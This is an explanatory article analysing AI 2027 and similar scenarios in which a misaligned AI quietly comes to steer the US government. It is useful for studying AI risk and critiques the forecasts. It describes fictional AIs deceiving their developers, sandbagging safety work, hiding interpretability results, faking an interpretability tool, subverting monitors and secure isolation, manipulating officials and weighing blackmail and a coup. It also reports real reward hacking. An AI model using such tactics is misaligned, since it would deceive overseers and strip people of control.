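# AI 2027 and other 2020s scenarios of AI co-opting governments

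## What these scenarios are and how to read them

Since 2022 several writers have published detailed stories in which an artificial intelligence takes power from people within a few years. A recurring idea, more prominent in some stories than in others, is that an AI can gain control of a state without abolishing it. Presidents, ministers and generals keep their offices, but they depend on the AI for advice and approve what it wants. The best-known version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. *AI 2027* imagines an American company's AI that still needs permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, though the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations", and by 2029 human leadership is only a charade.

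An AI co-opts a government when it comes to steer the state's decisions while officials and institutions stay formally in charge. The officials keep nominal authority, which is the legal right to make decisions they no longer make in practice. Nominal authority already exists among humans and can be harmless. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and nobody supposes that the monarch writes the laws. The officials in these scenarios are worse placed, because most of them believe for a long time that they are still deciding.

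A government that usually follows its advisers is not necessarily co-opted. A finance minister who follows her economists nine times in ten keeps control of her decisions as long as she can get a second opinion, understand the reasoning and refuse the tenth time. In *AI 2027*, humans have lost that second opinion because they leave the checking to other AIs, and the leading AI has subverted the checks.

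An open coup, by contrast, removes the people in office by force or threat, and everybody can see that it has happened. Destroying a government removes the offices too. Either would give opponents something to resist, which is why the AI in *AI 2027* avoids both. The AI Futures Project writes that the AI could plausibly stage a coup at the end of 2027, but that people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works through the existing political establishment instead. An intact state is also useful to the AI, because the same officials who could order a shutdown can deploy it in the army and clear land for its factories. Co-option can still end violently. In that version of the story, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, long after it has gained control.

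### Misalignment, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. This can happen because developers train a very large neural network by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, then look at how it behaves, rather than writing its goals into a program line by line. A company can train the AI on written rules and principles, but as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains, it has no way to check whether the training worked as intended. If the people or programs doing the scoring cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, they reward both equally. The AI may then learn to look good to its supervisors, which is close to what they wanted but can lead to very different behaviour. Flattering users is a mild example. In the scenarios, the AI's goals move further from what its developers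 intended, until it is secretly working against them.

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That includes mathematics and programming, but also planning, negotiation and office politics, which would help it co-opt a government.

In these scenarios, AI usually reaches superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI doing AI research. Better AIs speed up the research, which produces better AIs, and the cycle shortens. AI Futures Project measures the effect with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. If a company makes as much of this progress in a week as it would make in a week and a half without AI, its multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier excludes the other main source of progress, growth in computing power, to which AI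 Futures Project attributes about half of current gains.

In AI 2027, an intelligence explosion compresses years of discovery into weeks and then slows. Suppose that ordinary human research halves the computing cost of training a given model every year. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. AI 2027 estimates that this might happen five or ten times before research met the same diminishing returns that humans would have met after five or ten years.

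### The works and what their authors claim for them

Most of the discussion concerns three works. The earliest is the short story "It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World", by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Readers know it as "Clippy", after its AI. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" in 2025, and *AI 2027* appeared later that year.

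| Work | Author | Date | Form | What the author claims for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World" (Clippy) | Gwern Branwen | 2022 | Short story | Fiction |
| "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" | Joshua Clymer | 2025 | Fictional scenario | A way a takeover could happen |
| *AI 2027* | Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean | 3 April 2025 | Scenario with two endings and research supplements | A forecast: the authors' best guess, aiming at "predictive accuracy" |

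The last column matters because it affects how each scenario can be checked. *AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a dated story of one possible future, written to be specific enough to check. It also has fictional elements, including an invented company called OpenBrain and an invented Chinese rival called DeepCent. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described it as a "detailed fictional scenario". Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, said that the scenario could be read either as a forecast or as speculative fiction grown out of the culture of the AI companies, and recommended both readings. Because *AI 2027* is a forecast told as a story, events can show it to be wrong in a way that they cannot show Gwern's story to be wrong. Readers can still ask of any of the three scenarios whether each step would lead to the next.

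When *AI 2027* was published, its team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most mental work, but they put even odds on a somewhat later date. They also did not claim that the scenario's dates were the most reasonable ones to plan around. Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the team's text to make it readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers take it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that about four in five possible futures would move more slowly.

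### How the team wrote AI 2027

In most stories, the author knows the ending and arranges events to reach it. Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who leads the AI Futures Project, objects to using that method to write about the real future, because reality "isn't trying to entertain anyone or prove a point". His team therefore began AI 2027 with the period up to the middle of 2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues recount that they then scrapped the draft and started again, many times.

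AI 2027 has two endings, which do not have the same standing as forecasts. The team wrote the race ending first, after dropping earlier drafts, by following what they found most plausible at each step. In it, OpenBrain keeps using a suspect AI for fear of losing to China, and humans go extinct. The team then wrote the slowdown ending, in which the company draws back. For this one they started from the same decision and asked what would most probably leave humans in control, so they chose the better outcome in advance. They recommend neither ending as a plan.

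AI Futures Project reports that outsiders contributed to the work through about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, dozens of them experts in AI governance or technical research. (Other counts on the project's website range from "more than a dozen" exercises to over 30, perhaps because the team kept running them.) In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and companies and react to each other's moves. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, its exercise lasts four hours and suits 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists.

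The exercises probably made the politics less naive than if one author had imagined them alone. They are weaker evidence that the story is true. They start in April 2027, when an American company already has a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding the company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply, and China has already stolen a copy. The players therefore never test whether either of these things will happen. Similarly, many people are listed as reviewers of the draft, but that doesn't mean they agreed with its conclusions.

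The team's other credential is a forerunner. On 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote out a history of the coming five years by the same method, imagining 2022, taking it as given, and going on to 2023. He expected the actual world to "diverge quickly" from it. On the AI 2027 website the team says that the essay got many things wrong but foresaw four developments:

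- chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers;
- inference scaling, which means spending more computing power while a model is answering;
- sweeping controls on the export of AI chips;
- training runs costing $100 million.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside check, graded 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 totally correct. Its yearly figures add up to nine more that were ambiguous or partly right and seven that were wrong. Five of the seven were for 2024, as one would expect for the most distant year. This is one person's grading, but it shows a strong record for an essay of that age.

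The errors in *What 2026 looks like* also cluster by subject. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He had also wrongly expected AI agents to come out of training on games such as Diplomacy. His largest error concerned propaganda. He had predicted that by 2026 the internet would be divided into a few territories, each with its own AI censorship and persuasion, and that Western governments would be paralyzed because their politicians had been shaped by this system. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", then wondered whether the effect might be real but hard to observe. This error is relevant to co-option because the essay predicted AI capabilities well but was poor at predicting how much AI would change what people in politics believe.

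### Why a useful story can be an improbable one

Before publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project warned that any forecast that specific "will inevitably be inaccurate". Co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detail makes a forecast less likely to be true but gives people a definite hypothesis to work with. The team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as that level of detail would allow.

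The price of detail is easy to calculate. Suppose a story needs ten things to happen, each has an 80% chance, and none depends on any other. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Every step in the story is a good bet and the story as a whole is a bad one. To make it as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

Real events depend on one another, which changes the combined probability. An AI that already outdoes human researchers is more likely to outdo human lobbyists too. Dependence of this kind can raise the total well above 11%, though never above the probability of the least likely step. It can also lower the total, if an early success for the AI frightens a government into acting. An author should therefore estimate how likely each step is given everything before it, and writing period by period forces them to do so.

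An outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. *AI 2027* could be wrong about the leading company, the Chinese theft and the year, and an AI might still end up steering a government in some other way. If there were eight mutually exclusive ways this could happen, each with a 5% chance, a story about any one of them would probably prove false, but the outcome would have a 40% chance. These numbers are invented, and the chances of the different ways things could end well add up in the same way. The tabletop exercises illustrate how much the scenarios can vary. Most runs end with superintelligence, but the AI is sometimes obedient and sometimes misaligned, governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel", Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs include a world war.

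Kokotajlo told Collier that writing a possibility out in full can raise or lower one's estimate of its likelihood. Something that sounded crazy may turn out to consist of steps that each make sense, or a familiar idea may turn out to have plot holes that nobody can fix. He also thinks that people who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress often talk past each other and would do better to exchange stories. He presents this as a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which one gives a probability for a single event by a single date. These benefits are real, but he does not dwell on the risk that readers tend to find a vivid story more believable as the details accumulate, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

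The later parts of *AI 2027* also deserve less trust than the earlier ones, as the scenario itself acknowledges. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends. It describes April 2027 as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and it compares predicting October 2027 to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player. The AI wins over the American government in the months after that, so the scenario's account of co-option falls entirely within its most speculative part.

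Many of these scenarios depend on officials coming to rely on an AI so heavily that they stop deciding for themselves. This assumption can be tested separately from the dates. If officials would not do this, none of those scenarios can happen as described, however fast the technology advances. If they would, a forecast that is several years too early means only that the danger comes later.

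## AI 2027 up to the vote to keep using Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, the American government starts to depend on a single company about a year before any AI tries to influence it. This happens because officials want better cyberweapons and fear China, and because some of the President's advisers lead technology companies. When researchers warn in October 2027 that the company's newest AI may be working against it, the government has no comparable AI of its own and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

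### OpenBrain and DeepCent

The AI Futures Project invented a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and assumed that its competitors would be three to nine months behind. In late 2025, OpenBrain is building the biggest datacentres in the world and focusing on AIs that can help with AI research. Its executives expect the advantage from these AIs to compound, since a better AI researcher can help build the next one sooner.

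DeepCent likewise stands in for Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In mid-2026, after years of American export controls, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership responds by nationalising AI research and making the companies share their ideas, data and chips in a group led by DeepCent. This makes good use of China's hardware but doesn't make up for the shortage. By August 2027 China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%.

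Much of the story's politics depends on one American AI company being clearly ahead, which is one of the scenario's weaker assumptions. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, so they assumed one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the assumption would have affected every later part of the scenario. He now thinks a close race is more likely. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) assumes such a race, with two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain.

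In a close race, companies would have less time to keep their best AIs to themselves, and officials could check one company's claims against another's. But Lifland also pointed out that the companies would then be racing each other as well as China, and that a government that favoured one company could probably help it beat the others. A close race might therefore only delay the government's dependence on one company.

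### How the government comes to rely on OpenBrain

Late in 2026 the Department of Defense quietly begins to buy more from OpenBrain, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The AI Futures Project imagines a type of contract that avoids much of the usual procurement process, though it is not at all confident about that detail. Bureaucracy still slows the work, which the military could do without at this stage.

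In January 2027, OpenBrain has a much stronger AI, Agent-2, and decides not to release it. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 250 people know what it can do: 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 officials, 15 of them from the White House. OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because nobody else could stop the company in time. In the team's view, Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps hold back OpenBrain's competitors.

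When OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government in February, officials are most interested in its ability to hack. Artificial intelligence rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever the current crisis is. Somebody mentions nationalising the company, and a staffer drafts a memo on the President's options. He defers to his advisers, leaders of the technology industry who argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and only adds some security requirements to the defence contract. The advisers may be right, but they have an obvious interest in keeping the government from taking over technology companies, and in the story nobody without such an interest gives him a second opinion.

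China then steals Agent-2. DeepCent still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace because it has fewer chips, but American officials now have to treat the race as real. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The White House also adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

From May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some foreign staff, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, who it fears might become whistleblowers. The measure is aimed at Chinese spies, but it also removes some of the employees most likely to object to the company's actions. America's allies know even less. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts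 only public release as deployment.

In July the other American companies ask for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports OpenBrain. The company then releases a smaller version of its next model, Agent-3, and announces that it has achieved AGI. 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House knows the company is unpopular and offers job training and unemployment insurance, but it believes the US would lose to China if it stopped developing AI.

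By August the President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, worries that the AIs could be doing the same. He also wonders whether it is safe to connect them to military command systems. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient, but nobody outside the company can check this. The AIs have not co-opted the government yet, but the President no longer has the independent advice he would need to notice if they did.

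Officials agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for the datacentres, and a small group plans for an AI escaping human control, which most officials think unlikely. They put more effort into planning for the US losing its lead. One plan is to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take other companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and make the government even more dependent on it. Diplomats also study a possible arms control treaty, but China's overtures produce no agreement.

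### The four agents and the progress multiplier

OpenBrain's rise depends on four AIs, each of which helps build the next. The table lists their abilities, their effect on algorithmic progress, and how closely their goals match the Spec, OpenBrain's document on how its AIs should behave.

| AI and date in the story | Ability | Algorithmic progress compared with humans alone | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
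| Agent-1, early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly but is bad at long tasks | 1.5x, later 2x | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | Almost as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments, but worse than most OpenBrain scientists at choosing them | 3x | Mostly match the Spec |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | Superhuman coder, with 200,000 copies running | 4x, rising to 10x by June | Misaligned, but it does not plot against the company |
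| Agent-4, September 2027 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human, with 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human speed | About 50x | Misaligned, and it works against the company |

The third column is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which covers only improvements in algorithms. The other half of progress comes from computing power, which continues to grow at its usual rate.

In June 2027, when algorithmic progress is running at 10 times its unaided rate, total progress is therefore

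0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

times normal, which the team rounds to about 5. The same sum gives 2.5 for Agent-3 in March, when the team writes "roughly 2x", and 25.5 for Agent-4 in September.

These multipliers are small compared with the amount of labour involved. Agent-3's copies are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. Agent-3 is weaker at this, so OpenBrain keeps its best human researchers. In June its research would go half as fast without them.

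In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated the effect of a superhuman coder by assuming that it would speed up coding about 100 times, then asking how much this would help with everything else. They thought that a company could move its chips more quickly between projects (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They lowered the estimate slightly because identical copies would share blind spots. Together these guesses gave a gain of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5, and the story uses 4.

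They also tried this method on the next milestone, an AI as good as the best human at every part of AI research, but faster and cheaper. It gave a multiplier of 417, which they thought was too high. Two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. The surveys were very small. Both estimates also include the same factor of 2.5 for replacing ordinary researchers with the best ones, which the forecasters based on answers from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If those answers were wrong, both estimates would be off in the same direction. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The general claim that AIs would speed up research is more plausible than any of these specific multipliers.

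A multiplier of 10 means research is going 10 times as fast as humans alone could manage at that stage. This is not necessarily 10 times as fast as in 2024, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Lifland told AXRP that the team's original timelines model, which estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, did not account for this difference, so it overestimated how much AI would speed up progress before then.

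He argued that the takeoff forecast, which covers what happens after the superhuman coder, avoids the mistake. The forecasters estimated how long humans would need for each stage, then divided by the multiplier. For example, they thought humans would probably need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Their simulation, in which the multiplier rose from 5 to 25 during that stage, reduced this to about four months. The estimates of four professional forecasters they consulted averaged closer to seven months.

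### Why Agent-4 is misaligned

In the AI Futures Project's account, OpenBrain trains its AIs to be honest, as the Spec requires, but mostly rewards them for succeeding at long, difficult tasks. It can check their honesty in only a few areas.

Agent-3 passes its honesty tests on well-defined machine learning problems, because researchers can tell true answers from false ones and reward the true ones. They cannot do this with political or philosophical questions, so Agent-3 answers those with whatever the user seems to want to hear. It sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull experimental results look exciting. As honesty training continues, researchers catch it doing this less often, which could mean that it has become either more honest or better at lying.

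The training also changes the AI's goals. Gathering information, accumulating resources and impressing people all help an AI with its tasks. The team supposes that the AI at first does these things because it has worked out that they will make it a better assistant. That reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually weakens it, while the habits that earned the reward remain. The AI ends up pursuing knowledge and resources for their own sake.

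Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more of this training. Only a small part of the training concerns honesty, and Agent-3, a less capable AI, does much of the supervising. Agent-4 learns what looks good to its supervisor. It comes to like succeeding at tasks and making AI more capable, and it treats the rest of the Spec as a chief executive might treat regulations that limit profits.

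Agent-3 also has the wrong goals, but it doesn't think much about them and mostly does as it is told. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and it is willing to deceive the company to achieve them. It does not try to escape, because the company will trust it with more and more work as long as it appears loyal. That work includes designing its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 intends to make loyal to itself.

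The team has little confidence in the details. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several other possibilities, including that the AI fully or partly adopts the goals its developers intended, or that it wants to be rewarded. Lifland recalled giving the story's version a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also told AXRP that the team didn't base its decision to make the AI misaligned on a model like the takeoff forecast. Misalignment was the middle view on the team when the work began, and he is "generally confused" about how likely alignment is to succeed. The AI Futures Project adds that Agent-4 might well care about people to some extent.

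The story doesn't depend on this exact set of goals, since more power would also help an AI pursue many other goals. But it does depend on the AI deliberately hiding what it wants, and the evidence for that was weaker when the team was writing. They cite a training run in which OpenAI's models cheated to get higher scores and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. This is good evidence that rewarding results can teach an AI to cheat, but not that an AI would go on to form a long-term plan against the company that made it. These models also revealed their cheating in their reasoning.

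OpenBrain's AIs before Agent-3 reasoned in English, which people could read. From Agent-3 onward, they think mostly in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if AIs at this level still reasoned in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. OpenBrain switched away from English to improve performance, and the switch is part of why the committee later has difficulty judging Agent-4.

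In September the safety team nevertheless finds evidence against Agent-4. It appears to be holding back on some safety research, and to be thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and similar warnings have been false alarms before. The team has also shown that its methods would probably fail to remove hostile goals from an AI that had them, but not that Agent-4 has them. Together, the findings are suggestive but well short of proof. OpenBrain may be lucky to have even this much evidence, since AI 2027 considers it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such an AI.

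The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 while the team investigates, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if the replacement is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but do not agree. By now Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work, including its defence against Chinese hackers, so switching it off would disrupt the company even without a race.

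### The leaked memo and the 6–4 vote

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public learns that Agent-4 exists, that it could do most office jobs and help make biological weapons, and that some of the people who built it do not trust it. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. One American in five now considers AI the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and call for a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

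The White House, already nervous, worries that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and also about unemployment and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when employees protest. Instead it amends the defence contract to create the Oversight Committee, which includes several government employees alongside the company's leaders. The administration then announces that OpenBrain was out of control but that the government has now established proper oversight.

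The committee gives officials a say in whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, but they share the decision with the executives whose project they are supposed to judge, and they rely on the company for information. They also belong to an administration that has spent most of the year trying to beat China with the project. The backlash has increased the government's control, but the committee still doesn't have much more reason to be cautious.

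The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. If the company keeps trusting Agent-4, they say, it has a serious chance of taking over. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiate a treaty at the last moment, and both seem extreme. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

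The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The scenario's alternative ending follows from the opposite choice. Humans make the decision in both endings, and a committee member could vote with the majority without being corrupt or stupid.

Everybody accepts that DeepCent is two months behind, and members can easily picture what losing the race would mean, but they have to infer the danger from Agent-4 from ambiguous tests. If both outcomes would be catastrophic, it seems reasonable to the majority to guard against the one with better evidence. A pause would also hurt the executives immediately, while the harm from continuing might never come. The compromise makes it even easier to vote to continue, because members can tell the public that they have acted on the warnings.

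The committee makes a serious mistake in weighing misalignment against winning the race as if they were separate questions. If Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, staying ahead of China would not keep Americans in control, because the lead would belong to Agent-4.

It may also overestimate how far a pause would set OpenBrain back. In August, before Agent-4 arrived, OpenBrain's multiplier was 25 and DeepCent's was 10. OpenBrain also had twice as much computing power as all of China. If Agent-3 could have kept up a similar pace, OpenBrain could have gone back to using it without immediately falling behind, although time spent on a safer design would have used up some of the lead. Nobody in the scenario's debate makes this calculation.

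After the vote in the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain changes the Spec slightly and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with the danger. The researchers who lost the argument have no better test to offer and can only hope that the fixes worked.

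## AI 2027's race ending: how Agent-5 gains the government

In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-4 returns to its main task of designing its successor, Agent-5, after the committee's 6–4 vote. It is more careful than before, because another scandal would prove its critics right. It has to build a more capable AI that wants what its maker wants, a problem OpenBrain failed to solve. Agent-4 gets further than OpenBrain did, but it isn't sure what it wants. Like a person, it has conflicting drives and cannot tell which of them are its real goals. So it gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the question of what that means in detail for later.

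This goal explains much of Agent-5's politics. Because Agent-5 wants to remove every threat to Agent-4, it can't lobby for one particular law and then stop, as an AI with a narrower goal could. One of the biggest threats is the American government, which could order OpenBrain to shut down both AIs.

To design Agent-5, Agent-4 studies the inner workings of neural networks, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Weaker AIs read most of this research and flag some of Agent-4's lies about it. When OpenBrain's staff ask for an explanation, Agent-4 tells them that the work is too complicated for humans, which is partly true, and deliberately confuses them because a clear explanation might let them use its discoveries to correct its goals. The safety team sends more urgent memos, which the company ignores. Agent-4 then creates Agent-5 by untangling its own circuits and rewriting much of itself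 as long but readable computer code.

*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, suggests that Agent-4 might instead hold back work on a replacement whose loyalty it could not guarantee. The AI Futures Project assumes that Agent-4 can guarantee that loyalty, partly because it can test designs with copies of itself inside them, which human researchers cannot easily do.

### November 2027: winning over the Oversight Committee

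After some debate, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally, running 400,000 copies that share a memory. At AI research, each copy is twice as far above the best human genius as that genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist. Nobody has trained Agent-5 in politics, but it learns quickly and can study the company's emails and internal messages. It is soon better at office politics than any group of humans.

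At this stage Agent-5 seeks more autonomy, which only the Oversight Committee can grant. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop the project and makes sure none appears. It also works out what evidence would make the committee trust it and quickly supplies that in polished form, so anyone who still suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. For example, it builds a fake interpretability tool, a program that is supposed to read an AI's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

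The committee also relies on older AIs to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-3 and Agent-4 are less capable than Agent-5 and cost more to run, so OpenBrain is reluctant to use them and leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is far too weak for the job. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system. Human engineers can still read all of the code, because showing them a fake version would be too risky for Agent-5, but they no longer understand it.

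This deception is hard to keep up. Replying to Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland pointed out that humans could discover it if they had a reliable way to check whether an AI is trustworthy, even if they couldn't build a trustworthy one. The AIs would have to keep humans from finding such a check. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that it might be a significant constraint on an AI only somewhat more capable than humans. Agent-5 is at its least capable in November, when the committee is deciding how far to trust it.

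The committee sees prototypes of what Agent-5 could do with more freedom. It could run power plants and datacentres more efficiently, develop very profitable products and lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf. Working with the military, it could carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race. The members are jubilant and give it more autonomy in all these areas. They leave the monitoring system in place, so they can believe they have kept control. AI 2027 portrays the committee as easy to persuade, because its members had already decided that Agent-4 was probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

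That same month the President has another chance to stop the race. DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's General Secretary fears that the United States will use its AI to overthrow his government. Chinese safety researchers have also convinced him that the AIs may be misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans favour negotiating. But the President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues.

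This is probably the government's best opportunity to refuse. In October the main argument against slowing down was that China would take the lead. Now China is offering to stop too, and officials do not yet depend on Agent-5. The President could turn down the offer without being manipulated by an AI, since leaders often refuse to negotiate when they think they are about to win. But OpenBrain's argument leaves no circumstances in which the race should stop, since the narrow lead in October and the wider lead in November both count as reasons to continue.

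### December 2027: advising the people in charge

Agent-5 gradually proves its value to the administration. Access is expensive and restricted, but Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly through a charming video avatar, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. The AI Futures Project compares it to the best employee anyone has ever had, working at 100 times normal speed, and writes that within a few months, losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once.

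Agent-5 now tries to influence what these people decide. It explains complicated issues better than any human and finds better ways to achieve their goals than they could themselves. They recognise this, but don't notice that it plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. It also trades favours, perhaps by telling one official that a certain senator cares about some project and might support the official's agenda in return for help with it. Human aides do this sort of thing every day, so an investigator would find little to object to.

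As a precaution, the government runs the copies of Agent-5 that handle classified information on separate, highly secure machines, and these copies have special training in keeping secrets. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post by someone who has run the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, recommends that governments take a similar precaution and avoid large shared memory banks, so that copies of one AI cannot easily coordinate. In AI 2027 the precaution fails because Agent-5 has built in subtle ways for the copies handling classified information to pass useful secrets to the others.

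Officials who use Agent-5 heavily give up their privacy and gradually lose their ability to work without it. Some officials refuse to use it. Their colleagues call them luddites if their reasons are ideological and dinosaurs otherwise. Agent-5 remains gracious. Rivals who use it then outperform the officials who refuse.

Refusing Agent-5 is much harder than turning down a bad adviser, because an official who stops using it gives up its help while her rivals keep it. She will probably lose influence to somebody who trusts it more. A rule that applied to everyone would remove this disadvantage, but the people who could make one now talk to Agent-5 for hours a day.

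### Why Agent-5 does not attempt a coup

The AI Futures Project thinks Agent-5 could attempt a coup, and the disruption in December would give it a pretext. But Agent-5 has little physical power of its own, and people have armies and nuclear weapons and could probably still shut it down.

It is also in no hurry. Agent-5 ultimately wants resources from space, and starting a few years later would cost it only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually have. A failed coup could cost it everything. Suppose that waiting three years cost a millionth of the eventual prize but raised the chance of success from 95% to 96%. The gain would be about

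0.01 ÷ 0.000001 = 10,000

times the cost. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI with such long-term goals would accept almost any delay that made success more likely.

The argument depends on delay helping Agent-5. More time also gives people more chances to discover the deception and lets other AIs catch up. Agent-5 can wait because it hides its goals well and expects to become stronger relative to humans. An AI that feared imminent discovery, or cared mostly about the next few months, might attempt the coup instead.

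Agent-5 therefore works through the existing institutions and mostly obeys the law. The AI Futures Project says Agent-5 might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it were extremely sure it wouldn't get caught. A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial, and the public remembers that earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes never came true.

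Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the history of the conquistadors had heavily influenced him. Hernán Cortés arranged to meet the Aztec emperor, took him prisoner and made him tell his people that all was well and that they should follow Cortés's orders. Agent-5 similarly benefits from the authority of existing officials, but it doesn't have to threaten most of them.

The AI Futures Project describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Humans still have plenty of physical power in early 2028, since Agent-5 has no robot army yet and somebody could presumably cut the electricity to a datacentre. But they are unlikely to want to, because the economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and the people with the authority to order a shutdown rely on Agent-5 to tell them whether they need one. The choice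 of December therefore depends on a judgement about when officials stop being able to recognise the danger, and the exact month is much less certain than the general order of events.

### 2028: the arms scare and the special economic zones

By mid-2028, Agent-5's copies have been running for six months at an average of about 200 times human speed, giving them the equivalent of about 100 years of shared history. Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. Officials still have to approve its major decisions, and they almost always do.

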